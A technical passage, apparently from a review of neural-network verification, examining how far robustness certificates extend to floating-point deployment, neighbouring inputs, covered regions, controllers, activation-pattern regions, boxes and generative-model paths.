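Let M be the computed gap at x between the predicted class and a rival, and let K limit how fast the real-number gap changes. Let E₁ be an upper limit on the rounding error in the gap at x, and E₂ the same for every input in the ball. The certificate is valid if, for every rival,

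M − K · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The real-number gap at x is at least M − E₁. Moving up to ε from x reduces it by at most K · ε, and rounding at the new input can reduce the computed gap by at most E₂. If M − E₁ − K · ε − E₂ is positive, the program returns the same label.

For example, let M = 0.6, K = 2 and ε = 0.29. The ordinary Lipschitz check leaves a surplus of 0.02. The certificate remains valid if E₁ and E₂ are 0.004 each, but the corrected check rejects it if they are 0.012 each. The calculation must also show that no number in the network becomes too large for the format.

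The certificate now applies to the program that runs, so the containment proof again holds for every input the format can represent. A neighbour at distance d has a certified radius of ε − d, provided the certifier rounds d up and the difference down.

Murray's certifier takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. The correction lowered certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding errors before deployment recovered most of the loss. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but not the certifier itself, which is a separate program.

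### The same network on different hardware

Changing the order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Hardware that does many calculations in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so a network may not always compute the same function, even on one machine.

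Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers need to analyse the deployed network together with its hardware and software. Exact arithmetic inside the verifier doesn't help, because the proof still applies to the network computed with real numbers rather than the deployed one. They built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the calculations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

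Murray's error limits cover part of this problem. They hold for any order of adding the products in a layer, although the machine-checked proof covers only one order. They assume standard rounding and a known number format. A certificate for a network in 32-bit arithmetic doesn't carry over to a 16-bit version. For the networks that Murray tested, the 16-bit error limits are too large for useful certification.

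## What many certified inputs establish together

Suppose somebody has certified the inputs x₁ to x_k at radii r₁ to r_k, all for one fixed classifier, and nobody has checked y. Each certificate guarantees y a radius of r_i minus its distance from x_i. The best guarantee from a single ball is the largest of these values:

max_i ( r_i − ‖y − x_i‖ ).

Together, the certificates can guarantee more, because a move that leaves one ball may end inside another.

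### Two overlapping balls

Suppose the inputs are points in the plane with L2 distance, and (−0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0) each have a certificate of radius 1. The origin is 0.6 from both centres, so each certificate alone guarantees it a radius of 0.4. The point (0.5, 0) is 0.5 from the origin and outside the left-hand ball, but it is inside the right-hand one. The uncovered points nearest the origin lie just above (0, 0.8) and just below (0, −0.8), where the two circles cross. The two balls together therefore guarantee the origin a radius of 0.8, twice what either guarantees alone.

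Two certified balls that overlap must have the same label, because any point in the overlap has the same label as both centres, and a classifier gives each point only one label. By the same argument, all the balls in a chain of overlapping balls have the same label, however long the chain. Overlaps can therefore expose false certificates, since if two certified balls with different labels overlap, at least one certificate is false for the system as a whole. That can happen when a system chooses its noise separately for each input.

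A short calculation gives the guarantee for any two L2 balls whose centres lie on opposite sides of y. Let the centres be at distances a and b from y, with radii r and s. Take any input z that neither ball covers, at distance m from y, and let t be its position along the line through the centres, measured from y towards the first one. Because z is outside both balls,

m² − 2at + a² > r²  and  m² + 2bt + b² > s².

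Multiplying the first inequality by b and the second by a, then adding them, removes t:

m² > ( b(r² − a²) + a(s² − b²) ) / (a + b).

Every uncovered input is therefore farther from y than the square root of the right-hand side. In the example, that bound is √0.64 = 0.8. The formula doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so it also holds for images.

For instance, let y be a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose two copies of y, one with every value one level lower and one with every value one level higher, each have an L2 certificate of radius 0.5. Both copies are about 0.22 away from y, so each on its own gives y a radius of 0.28. Together they give y a radius of 0.45.

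With L-infinity distance, the same pair of images guarantees no larger radius around y than one image does. If each has a certificate for 8 levels, either one alone guarantees 7 levels around y. An attacker who raises one value of y by 8 levels and lowers another by 8 ends up 9 levels away from both certified images, where neither certificate applies.

### Searching for a second and a third ball

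Certifying y directly takes less work than certifying two of its neighbours, so a union is only worth the effort when the neighbours' certificates can establish more than y's own. Cullen and colleagues found that this is common with randomized smoothing. They first search for a better-placed second ball, using one ball at a time, and then use a union.

Once the second ball is fixed, the nearest uncovered point lies on the opposite side of the original input from the second centre. The program therefore places a third centre on that side, in line with the other two, and searches along the line for the position that gives the largest guarantee under the formula derived above.

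Cullen and colleagues tested this on smoothed versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, using 1,000 to 1,500 noisy copies for each estimate. On Tiny-ImageNet, the certified radius grew by 5% on average, which would turn a radius of 0.50 into 0.525. The gains increased with the noise level σ, and on MNIST with σ below 0.5, most certificates didn't improve. The results were better on CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, a method that rewards large certified radii. For those networks, the share of inputs certified at a given radius rose by about four percentage points.

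Searching for additional balls took up to 66 times as long as computing an ordinary smoothing certificate and increased the radius by a few per cent. For a Tiny-ImageNet image, the ordinary certificate took 0.12 seconds. Searching for a second ball took 1.13 or 2.87 seconds, depending on how the program calculated gradients, and adding a third took 5.61 or 7.95 seconds.

More balls would help even less. In the plane, the two circles cross at two points, and covering each point with another ball could raise the guarantee. In three dimensions, the surfaces of the two balls meet in a circle, and the additional balls have to cover the whole circle. Cullen and colleagues argue that the number required grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes a fourth ball pointless for images. They compare the problem to the kissing number, which is how many equal balls can touch a central one without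 overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions and 196,560 in 24. The comparison is only an analogy, since a few large balls could cover what many small ones can't, but large certified balls in the right places seem unlikely.

*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) enlarges certificates without using neighbouring inputs. The standard smoothing radius must hold for every classifier consistent with the estimated label probabilities at x. Measuring more at x, such as how fast those probabilities change, rules out some of these classifiers, so the certified region can be larger.

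Cullen and colleagues' search also has a statistical weakness. At each step, the program draws new noisy copies, estimates a radius and keeps it if it is larger than the best so far. Each estimate has its own chance of being too large, and a search for the largest radius tends to select those errors. Cullen and colleagues don't describe a correction. A simple remedy would be to use the search only to choose the centres, then re-estimate their radii from fresh samples.

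### From finitely many inputs to a whole region

A finite set of certificates can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose every point of a region lies within distance h of at least one tested input. If every tested input has a certificate of radius h, the certificates determine the classifier's label at every point in the region. If the certificates have radius h + ε, the classifier is also robust at every point in the region, with a radius of at least (h + ε) − h = ε.

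The number of certificates needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with its dimension. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of 0.2, so five of them span the range from 0 to 1 in one coordinate, and covering the unit cube in n dimensions takes 5ⁿ. No arrangement can use fewer, because each ball has a volume of 0.2ⁿ and the unit cube has a volume of 1. To guarantee a radius of 0.05 everywhere using certificates of radius 0.1, every input must be within 0.05 of a certified one, which takes 10ⁿ certificates.

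| Values per input | Certificates of radius 0.1 needed to determine every label | Certificates of radius 0.1 needed to guarantee a radius of 0.05 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 100,000 |
| 784 (an MNIST image) | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

These counts assume that every certification succeeds, which is impossible if the cube contains more than one label. Inputs very close to the decision boundary have exact radii close to zero, so finitely many certified balls always leave a gap along the boundary. Smaller balls can narrow the gap, but each halving of the radius requires 2ⁿ times as many balls to fill the same volume.

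With randomized smoothing, the chances of error also add up. If 3,125 certificates each have a 0.001 chance of being wrong, about three of them could be false, and one false certificate may leave part of the region without a valid guarantee. To keep the chance of any false certificate to 0.001, each certificate can have only a 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ chance of being wrong.

Reducing each certificate's risk of error shrinks its radius only slightly. Delattre and colleagues give a simplified smoothing radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which needs only a lower limit on the top label's probability. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the certified radius is 3.81σ at a risk of 0.001 and 3.62σ at a risk of 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. The number of balls is a far greater obstacle than their combined risk of error.

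### Controllers with few inputs

Covering a region is practical for some control systems, because a controller may need only a few numbers, such as a position and a speed. Researchers usually divide the range of these numbers into boxes, called cells, and run a verifier on each cell. Like a certified ball, a verified cell covers every input inside it, but its sides can have different lengths.

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) applies this to the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's state is only two numbers, but the final division has 341,523 cells. Larger cells would require fewer checks but would make the car's predicted movement less precise. If the prediction allows the car to stay in the same cell, the method can't prove that it will leave.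 The cells are therefore smallest where the car makes slow progress, including the bottom of the valley and part of the climb.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) adapts the cells to the decision boundary of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision. The program starts with one cell that contains every permitted input and uses a verifier to find which actions the network could advise there. If there is more than one, the program splits the cell and checks the parts, until each cell has a single action or reaches a minimum size. To save time, it can first run the network at the corners of a cell. If two corners lead to different actions, the program can split the cell without running the verifier.

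The smallest cells along the boundary still have several possible actions, since no finite division can eliminate all such cells. Katz and colleagues assume that the network takes the most dangerous of these actions. They then combine the cells with a model of how the aircraft move to calculate an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe state. Uncertainty about the action along the boundary makes this limit less precise but doesn't invalidate it. Katz and colleagues also warn that uniformly small cells require much more computation as the number of inputs to the network grows.

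A known Lipschitz constant can replace the verifier. If a function g has Lipschitz constant K, every state lies within τ of a grid point, and g exceeds Kτ at every grid point, then g is positive at every state. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) uses such a grid to prove that a controller will bring a randomly disturbed system into a stable region. The condition it verifies is that a function of the state falls on average at every step. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) applies the same idea to controllers that have to reach a target without entering a dangerous region, again by checking a slightly stricter condition only at the grid points.

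A smaller Lipschitz constant allows a coarser grid, and the reduction in grid points multiplies across dimensions. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) has the network learn the logarithm of the function that the proof needs. The allowance for the distance between grid points then applies to the exponent instead of the value itself, which usually weakens the bound much less. In the paper's worked example, the grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. A system with two state variables would then need at least 3,600 times fewer grid points, and one with four variables about 13 million times fewer.

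Irregular regions can be hard to cover with a grid, even in low dimensions. *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) requires a rectangular grid whose points all lie inside the region and whose L-infinity balls cover it. For a region with two narrow spikes, such a grid may not exist at a given spacing, because aligning the grid with one spike makes it miss the other. A finer or irregular set of points can still cover the region.

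### Do unseen images fall inside certified balls?

Covering every possible image is infeasible but may be unnecessary, because natural images occupy only a tiny part of the unit cube. If natural images were close enough together, balls around a large set of training images might contain most of the images the system receives later.

On MNIST, they don't. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distance between every pair of images with the same label. For each digit, even the closest two images were much more than 0.05 apart in L-infinity distance, and 0.05 was the largest radius in the 2021 verification contest. They put the share of test images covered by balls around the training images at 0%. This follows from the distances alone, so it would hold even if a verifier certified every training image at that radius. (They propose regions defined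 by the network's internal activity instead.)

A better verifier wouldn't necessarily solve this. Geng and colleagues give the example of a test image of the digit 1 whose closest training image is more than 0.2 away. The classifier gives the label 8 to an altered version of that training image 0.2 from the original. The exact radius at the training image is therefore at most 0.2, so no sound certificate there can include the test image.

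*On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) explains that researchers choose the standard radii small enough for every point in the ball to have the same true class as the centre. These radii are meant to cover small alterations by an attacker, not the usually much larger change from one photograph to another.

How much larger the balls could be depends on the distance between images of different classes. If a classifier labels two such images correctly and both have the same certified radius, that radius must be less than half the distance between them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports these distances for four image collections. The table gives L-infinity distances. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a selection of ImageNet classes.

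| Images | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images, and every remaining distance is more than twice the usual radius. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can then be correct and robust at the usual radius on all of the remaining images. Like the nearest-neighbour construction by Leino and colleagues, their proof builds the scores from distances, here the input's distance from each class.

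The same distances limit how large a shared radius could be. On MNIST, a radius shared by all training images can be at most 0.737/2, or about 0.37. That is nearly four times the usual radius, but only slightly more than 0.33, the distance Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen measured between the two closest images in the MNIST test set. Even an ideal classifier with this radius at every image would probably cover few unseen digits. Individual images far from any other class could have larger balls, but only if the network's decision boundary is equally far away.

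L2 distances lead to a similar conclusion. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the smallest L2 distance between images of different classes as 3.61 among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 3.03 among 10,000 MNIST images and 0.90 among 10,000 traffic sign images. Because 3.03 is less than twice 1.58, a common L2 radius for MNIST, no classifier can be correct and certified at that radius on both images of the closest MNIST pair.

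The usual L2 radii on CIFAR-10 are much smaller, between about 0.14 and 1, and reach few other images. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) plots the L2 distance from each of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images to its nearest neighbour of any class. Very few of the 500, if any, have another image especially close to them.

These measurements concern separate photographs in curated collections. Frames from a video, or copies of one image saved at different quality settings, can be much closer together, so the inherited radius may be useful for them.

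### What certified accuracy supports

Certificates at test images still give statistical information about unseen images. Alfarra and colleagues define certified accuracy as an average over the whole data distribution, and a test set gives an estimate of that average.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 620 of 1,000 test images and has a certificate of radius r for each of those 620. Let p be the share that would pass the same test if somebody ran it on the entire population. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading a random sample can be. For n independent draws, the probability that the observed share exceeds p by t or more is at most

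exp(−2nt²).

Setting this bound to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives t = 0.039, so with 95% confidence p is at least 0.62 − 0.039, or about 58%. The same share would give a lower limit of about 50% in a sample of 100 and nearly 61% in a sample of 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality works for any quantity between 0 and 1, so its lower limit is slightly lower than necessary for a plain count of passes and failures. An exact binomial calculation for 620 passes out of 1,000 gives about 59%.

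The test images must be independent random draws from the population the system will serve. The designers must also fix the classifier, the certifier and the radius before seeing the results. If they try 20 networks on the same test set and report the best one, the 95% confidence level no longer applies to it, because the best result may be partly due to chance. A search for the largest smoothing radius favours errors for the same reason. With randomized smoothing, a few of the 620 certificates may be false. If each has a 0.001 chance of error, this lowers the guaranteed share by at most 0.1 percentage points.

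The 58% applies even to images that nobody ever certifies, because a classifier's robustness doesn't depend on whether a certifier has run. If a new image is drawn at random and an attacker then changes it in any way they like, by up to r, the classifier still returns the original image's correct label in at least 58% of cases. This guarantee assumes that the attacker can't choose the image. An attacker who can will pick one of the remaining 42%, where the certificates offer no protection.

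For the same reason, the figure doesn't give the probability that a particular neighbour of a certified image is robust. If someone picks y because it lies just outside a certified ball, y is not a random draw. The share of robust inputs among such neighbours could be much higher or lower than 58%, and the test set contains no sample of them.

Even when an image is drawn at random, knowing something about it can greatly change the probability that the classifier is correct and certified on it. Suppose 90% of a traffic camera's images are taken by day and 10% at night, and the classifier is correct and certified on 68% of the daytime images but only 8% of the night-time ones. The overall share is 0.9 × 68% + 0.1 × 8% = 62%, but for an image known to be taken at night, the probability is 8%. Estimating that probability requires a separate random sample of night-time images.

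## Regions drawn from data or from the network's activations

Certified balls around MNIST training images contain almost none of the test images. Researchers have therefore tried to certify larger regions, each meant to hold many unseen inputs of one class. A verifier can prove that a network gives one label throughout such a region, but not that the label is right, because the true class isn't part of the network. Few people would doubt that the true class stays the same within a tiny ball, but for a larger region the designer needs some other reason to believe it, and that reason differs by method.

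### Clusters of labelled data

*DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses labelled data to choose the regions. It first divides the data into as many clusters as there are labels, using k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the cluster whose average is nearest. It then runs k-means again inside any cluster that contains several labels, and repeats this until every cluster has a single label.

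Each cluster then becomes a ball centred on its average point. Gopinath and colleagues set the radius to the members' average distance from the centre rather than the distance to the farthest member, because data are often sparse near the edge of a cluster and the true class may change there. If four members lie 1, 1, 2 and 4 away from the centre, the radius is 2 and the farthest member falls outside the region. The program verifies the densest clusters first, where density is the number of members divided by the radius.

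The explicit hypothesis is that every input within the radius has the cluster's label as its true class. The agreeing labels, the density and the reduced radius make this more plausible but don't prove it. Gopinath and colleagues warn that if the data are unrepresentative, the cluster's label and the network's prediction may match but be wrong for part of the region.

The verifier, Reluplex, handles one wrong label at a time. For a cluster with centre c, radius r and label A, it searches for an input x that satisfies

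‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r  and  score of B at x ≥ score of A at x.

The subscript 1 stands for L1 distance, the sum of the changes in all coordinates. If no such x exists, the network never returns B in the region. If the same holds for every other wrong label, the region is an ordinary certified ball around c, and an unseen input at distance d from c has a certified radius of r − d.

One test used a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its five inputs describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and its five labels are pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left". About 2.66 million labelled inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Reluplex had up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest:

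| Result | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Proof against every wrong label | 18 |
| Proof against some wrong labels, no answer in time for the rest | 9 |
| No answer in time for any label | 3 |
| Counterexample found | 6 |

(The published counts don't account for the other four.) A counterexample here may also mean that the hypothesis is false and the network is right, so the network's developers suggested looking for counterexamples that share three of their five values with nearby, correctly labelled inputs. Four of the six clusters still had such a counterexample. The experts accepted these as real errors but considered them borderline and of little importance.

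The 18 proofs cover less space than the clusters they came from. The program formed the clusters using L2 distance, which Reluplex can't express, so the program verified the L1 ball of the same radius instead. The L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball, but in five dimensions it fills only about 5% of the L2 ball's volume.

The results on MNIST were much worse. Clustering the 60,000 training images produced 4,524 clusters with more than one image and 3,029 with just one. A single image is its own average, so its region is a single point. Reluplex checked the ten densest clusters. In eight it found a counterexample for every wrong label, and in the other two for every wrong label but one.

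Proving full robustness requires ruling out every rival label, so a single counterexample or timeout prevents it. Some rivals are much easier to rule out than others. In those two MNIST clusters, the only label without a counterexample was the one with the lowest score at the centre, which had the largest gap to close. In the nine ACAS Xu clusters with partial proofs, the checks on the remaining labels timed out, so those labels may or may not have counterexamples.

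A proof that rules out only one wrong label can still be useful. Gopinath and colleagues give the example of a car that must never mistake a green traffic light for red, or red for green, but can tolerate mistaking green for yellow. The containment proof also works for such partial guarantees. If no input within r of c gets the label "red", then no input within r − d of a neighbour at distance d from c does either.

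In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proved 177 ACAS Xu regions safe, 125 against every wrong label and 52 only against particular ones. One region has its centre at (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33), in rescaled units, and an L1 radius of 0.28. Every input inside it gets "clear of conflict". An unseen input that differs from the centre by 0.02 in each value is at an L1 distance of 0.10, so every input within 0.18 of it also gets that label. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a run-time guard that switches the system to a safe fallback action when an input is outside all the proven regions.

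### Patterns of active neurons

Two images of a handwritten 1 can differ greatly in their pixels and still activate nearly the same neurons. Geng and colleagues use this to define regions by activation patterns instead of by a centre and radius. An activation pattern consists of two sets of ReLU units, A and D. An input follows the pattern if it turns every unit in A on and leaves every unit in D off. The remaining units can be on or off.

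To find a pattern for one class, a program runs the network on all the training images of that class and counts how often each unit is on. Given a threshold δ between 0.5 and 1, a unit goes into A if it is on for at least a fraction δ of the images, and into D if it is on for at most a fraction 1 − δ. For example, with 1,000 images and δ = 0.99, a unit that is on for 993 images goes into A, one that is on for 4 goes into D, and one that is on for 600 stays free.

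Lowering δ fixes more units, so fewer inputs follow the pattern. The table shows the published counts summed over the ten MNIST digits. The last column gives the number of times a test image follows another digit's pattern.

| δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern (of 10,000) | Test images of the digit 1 that do so (of 1,135) | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
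| 1.00 | 9,749 | 1,124 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 959 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 456 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 126 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, far fewer than 99% of the images follow the pattern, because the threshold applies to each unit separately. An image doesn't follow the pattern if it differs from it at even one of the hundreds of fixed units.

Patterns are easy to give to a complete verifier. For each unit that the pattern fixes, the verifier sets the output equal to the input or to 0 and constrains the sign of the input, so the unit doesn't need an on/off switch. On an MNIST network with 1,024 units, the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 fixes 745, leaving at most 279 undecided.

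For that digit, the verifier Marabou proved that every input following the δ = 0.99 pattern gets the label 1, however far it is from any training image. The region contains 959 of the digit's 1,135 test images, which is the 84% in the paper's abstract. The shares for the other digits are lower, down to 71% for the digit 8. Marabou also proved that no input can follow the δ = 0.99 patterns of two different digits, but at δ = 1, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits.

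The one-neuron network from earlier shows why such a region can be so large. Its unit is off for every t up to 1.04, so all these inputs share one activation pattern. The score gap is 1 throughout this region, so a one-line proof shows that every input in it gets the same label. The region includes t = −3, which lies outside the complete verifier's ball around t = 0.

### Patterns combined with balls

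When a pattern's region is too large to verify, a program can instead verify just the part that lies inside a norm ball. Geng and colleagues tried this on seven MNIST images, each with a known counterexample at the radius used in the 2021 verification contest. By requiring inputs to follow the δ = 0.99 pattern as well, they verified all seven images at an L-infinity radius of 0.05 and six at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.9, they verified three of seven images at 0.12, ten times the contest's radius, but checked only one wrong label per image.

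These radii carry a weaker guarantee than an ordinary certified radius, because the proof covers only inputs that follow the pattern. The original counterexamples are still inside the ball, and the network still mislabels them, but the guarantee excludes them because they don't follow the pattern. A neighbour inside the ball therefore gets the guaranteed label only if it follows the pattern, and it doesn't automatically have a certified radius of 0.3 − d. The paper describes the tenfold increase on CIFAR-10 as an input space 10³⁰⁷² times bigger, but that number compares the volumes of whole balls, and the proof covers only part of the larger one.

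### Removing neurons that the proof doesn't need

A mined pattern usually fixes more units than the proof requires, and fixing the extra units excludes inputs unnecessarily. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for minimal patterns, in which freeing any fixed unit would make verification fail. A network can have several minimal patterns, and they may fix different numbers of units.

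The simplest search frees the fixed units one at a time and runs the verifier after each. If the proof still succeeds, the unit stays free. Otherwise, the search fixes it again. One pass is enough because freeing units only enlarges the region, so if freeing a unit made the proof fail, freeing it later, when more units are free, would make the proof fail too.

This takes one verifier call per fixed unit. A faster search frees a random group of units at each step. If s units are necessary and the program keeps each unit fixed with probability e^(−1/s), it keeps all the necessary ones fixed with probability (e^(−1/s))^s = 1/e, or about 37%. Each successful step therefore takes a few attempts and shrinks the set of candidates. A third search uses adversarial examples to choose a starting point. If an altered image gets the wrong label, the pattern must exclude it, so at least one unit where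 the image disagrees with the pattern must stay fixed. The verifier checks the candidate pattern at the end.

The results for the digit 1 on MNIST show the trade-off:

| Search | Units fixed | Verifier calls | Test images of the digit that follow the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the mined pattern) | 745 | 1 | 70.1% |
| One unit at a time | 491 | 745 | 98.6% |
| Random groups | 559 | 27 | 93.7% |
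| Adversarial examples first | 630 | 18 | 85.5% |

The 70.1% is puzzling, since the earlier paper gave 84% for the same digit and threshold. The first search's result also may not be minimal, because when a call took more than five minutes, the program left the unit fixed without establishing whether the proof required it.

The regions grew by factors of between a million and a billion for the three digits in the main results. Because an MNIST image has 784 values, a box becomes a billion times larger if each side grows by just 2.7%. The figures are rough estimates. The program picks a central training image, changes one pixel at a time until the image no longer follows the pattern, and multiplies the resulting ranges together to get the volume of a box. The corners of that box may lie far outside the region, so its volume is useful for comparing two patterns but isn't a lower limit on the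 volume of either pattern's region.

For ACAS Xu, Geng and colleagues report coverage directly for a two-dimensional slice of the inputs where the correct advice is "weak left". Verified balls around three reference inputs cover 4% of that area. The activation pattern shared by the three inputs covers 11%, and one mined from the whole area covers 26%. A reduced version of the mined pattern covers 32%, which leaves about two thirds of the area without a proof, even in this small problem.

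### What following a pattern tells you about a new input

Checking a new input against a pattern takes little computation, just one run of the network and a comparison of a few hundred on/off states. But the same run also produces the label. If a verified pattern for the digit 1 covers a new image, the proof guarantees that the network labels the image 1, which the run has already shown.

The proof doesn't give the image a radius either. An image can follow the pattern with one unit barely on, and a tiny change can then take it out of the region. Getting a radius takes a further calculation. Let p_k(y) be the number that enters fixed unit k at the new input y, and let L_k limit how fast that number changes. No fixed unit can switch within a distance of

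min_k |p_k(y)| / L_k,

so every input closer than this follows the pattern too and has the same label. In the one-neuron network, the number entering the unit is t − 1.04, which changes by 1 per unit of distance. At t = −3 the guaranteed radius is 4.04, very close to the exact radius of 4.05, while the Lipschitz constant of the scores gives only 0.01. In a real network the minimum runs over hundreds of units, and the limits L_k for the deeper layers are usually loose, so the radius would probably be far less impressive.

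A pattern might still provide evidence that the label is right, since an image that follows it has produced internal activity typical of genuine 1s. But the region comes from the network under test, so an error in the network can shape both the region and the label. In an extreme case, we could add a hidden unit to any two-class network that computes the score of class A minus the score of class B, without connecting the unit to the output. The unit is on exactly when the label is A. The pattern "this unit is on" therefore passes verification immediately and covers every input that the network labels A, including those it labels wrongly.

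High coverage is a doubtful measure of success. A verified pattern for the digit 1 covers only images that the network labels 1, rightly or wrongly, so the largest possible region for a class is the set of all inputs that get its label. A minimal pattern that covers 98.6% of the test 1s is close to that limit, so knowing that an image follows it adds little to knowing the image's label. The stricter mined patterns cover fewer images but may be better at filtering out odd ones. The verifier's proof doesn't establish this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

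The evidence so far is limited. Geng and colleagues show a test image that MNIST labels 7, although the verified pattern assigns it to the digit 1. They describe such images as ambiguous to people as well, so the fault may lie in the dataset. In 2024, Geng and colleagues tried patterns on VGG-19, a large image network that current verifiers can't handle. They generated 100 misclassified versions of each selected image, and none followed the pattern of the original class, which is what a successful proof would guarantee. For someone who has only the altered image, it matters more whether that image follows the pattern of the wrong class the network now assigns to it, but Geng and colleagues don't report this.

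### Boxes with unequal sides

An L-infinity ball allows the same maximum change in every coordinate. A box with separate limits for each coordinate, a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i, is more flexible because it can extend further in pixels that hardly affect the network's scores.

Most methods try to make the box's volume as large as possible, which can produce a region that is no use to neighbours. If a verifier has certified a box, an unseen input y inside it inherits an L-infinity radius equal to its distance from the nearest side,

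min_i min( y_i − a_i, b_i − y_i ).

A box with sides of 0.4 and 0.02 has a larger area than a square with sides of 0.08. But no input in the long box inherits a certified radius greater than 0.01, while the centre of the square inherits a radius of 0.04.

Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026), in *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?*, maximise a different measure, which they call the apothem. In a regular polygon, the apothem is the distance from the centre to the middle of a side. The natural counterpart for a box is the distance from the certified input to the nearest side. Their algorithm finds the box with the largest apothem, using a number of verifier calls proportional to the diameter of the input domain. They also prove that no algorithm based on verifier calls can find the box with the largest volume, even if each call took no time. In a preliminary comparison on MNIST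 and Fashion MNIST, the shortest side of their boxes was at least twice as long as in existing work.

The number of calls grows only logarithmically when the box must be an L-infinity ball, according to a companion paper, *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026).

Both papers also consider a box that contains every input with a given label. Any input outside this box must have a different label, even if it is far from any certificate. Suppose u and v range from 0 to 1 in the earlier toy classifier, where class A wins if 3u + 4v is greater than 5. Class A then requires u above 1/3 and v above 1/2, so an unchecked input with u = 0.2 has label B whatever v is. Inputs inside the box can have either label. For example, (0.9, 0.9) is A and (0.4, 0.6) is B. The companion paper proves that finding the smallest such box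 takes only a polynomial number of verifier calls, while the corresponding problem for certified boxes is intractable.

With these methods, the only reason to believe that one label is right throughout a certified box is that its points are close to the original input. That reason weakens as the box gets longer. If the network's output doesn't depend on the pixels that distinguish a 3 from an 8, the box can extend across the whole range of those pixels, and it will then include images of 8s that the network provably labels 3.

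### Paths through a generative model

A generative model offers another way to describe realistic variation. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers (a latent vector) into an image, and a matching encoder E turns an image into a latent vector. Averaging the latent vectors of a slanted 1 and an upright 1 and running the generator on the result can give a single stroke at an intermediate angle, whereas averaging the pixels of the two images gives two faint, overlapping strokes.

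For two images x₁ and x₂ of the same class, the straight path between their latent vectors is

z(t) = (1 − t) · E(x₁) + t · E(x₂), for t from 0 to 1.

The claim to prove is that f(G(z(t))) is the same label for every t. Whether that label is right depends on the generator. If both ends of the path show a 1, a well-trained generator should produce 1s in between. A path from a 3 to an 8 would have no single right label.

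If the generator and the classifier are both ReLU networks, a program can treat them as one long network and follow it along the path. It finds every value of t at which a unit switches on or off. Between two neighbouring switching points all the scores change linearly, so if the predicted class leads at both ends of a stretch, it leads throughout. For example, suppose a generator produces

G(t) = (3 + 2t, 4 − 8 · ReLU(t − 0.5)),

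and its images go to the toy classifier, which scores class A as 3u + 4v − 5 and class B as 0. The only switch is at t = 0.5. Class A leads by 20 at t = 0, by 23 at t = 0.5 and by 10 at t = 1, so three evaluations prove that the whole path has label A. If the lead became negative somewhere, the same calculation would give the exact share of the path that keeps the label.

The proof covers only the images the generator produces along this path. It may not cover the two original photographs, because encoding an image and generating it again rarely returns exactly the same pixels. The path is only a curve in the space of all possible images, so a new photograph with a little camera noise will almost certainly miss it. A larger latent region has a similar limitation, because if the latent vector has 100 numbers, the generated images form a set of at most 100 dimensions in a space that may have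 150,528.

A Lipschitz constant can extend the guarantee from the path to nearby inputs. In the example, class A's lead never falls below 10 on the path and changes by at most 5 per unit of L2 distance, so every input less than 2 from some point on the path also has label A. A real photograph at distance d < 2 from a generated image on the path then has a guaranteed radius of 2 − d. This helps with photographs only if the generator reproduces them very closely, because an error of one brightness level in every value moves a 224-by-224 colour image farther than most certified L2 radii. If the generator's training data contained no stop signs covered in snow, the generator may have no latent vector for one, however large the certified latent region is.

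## Properties required of every possible input

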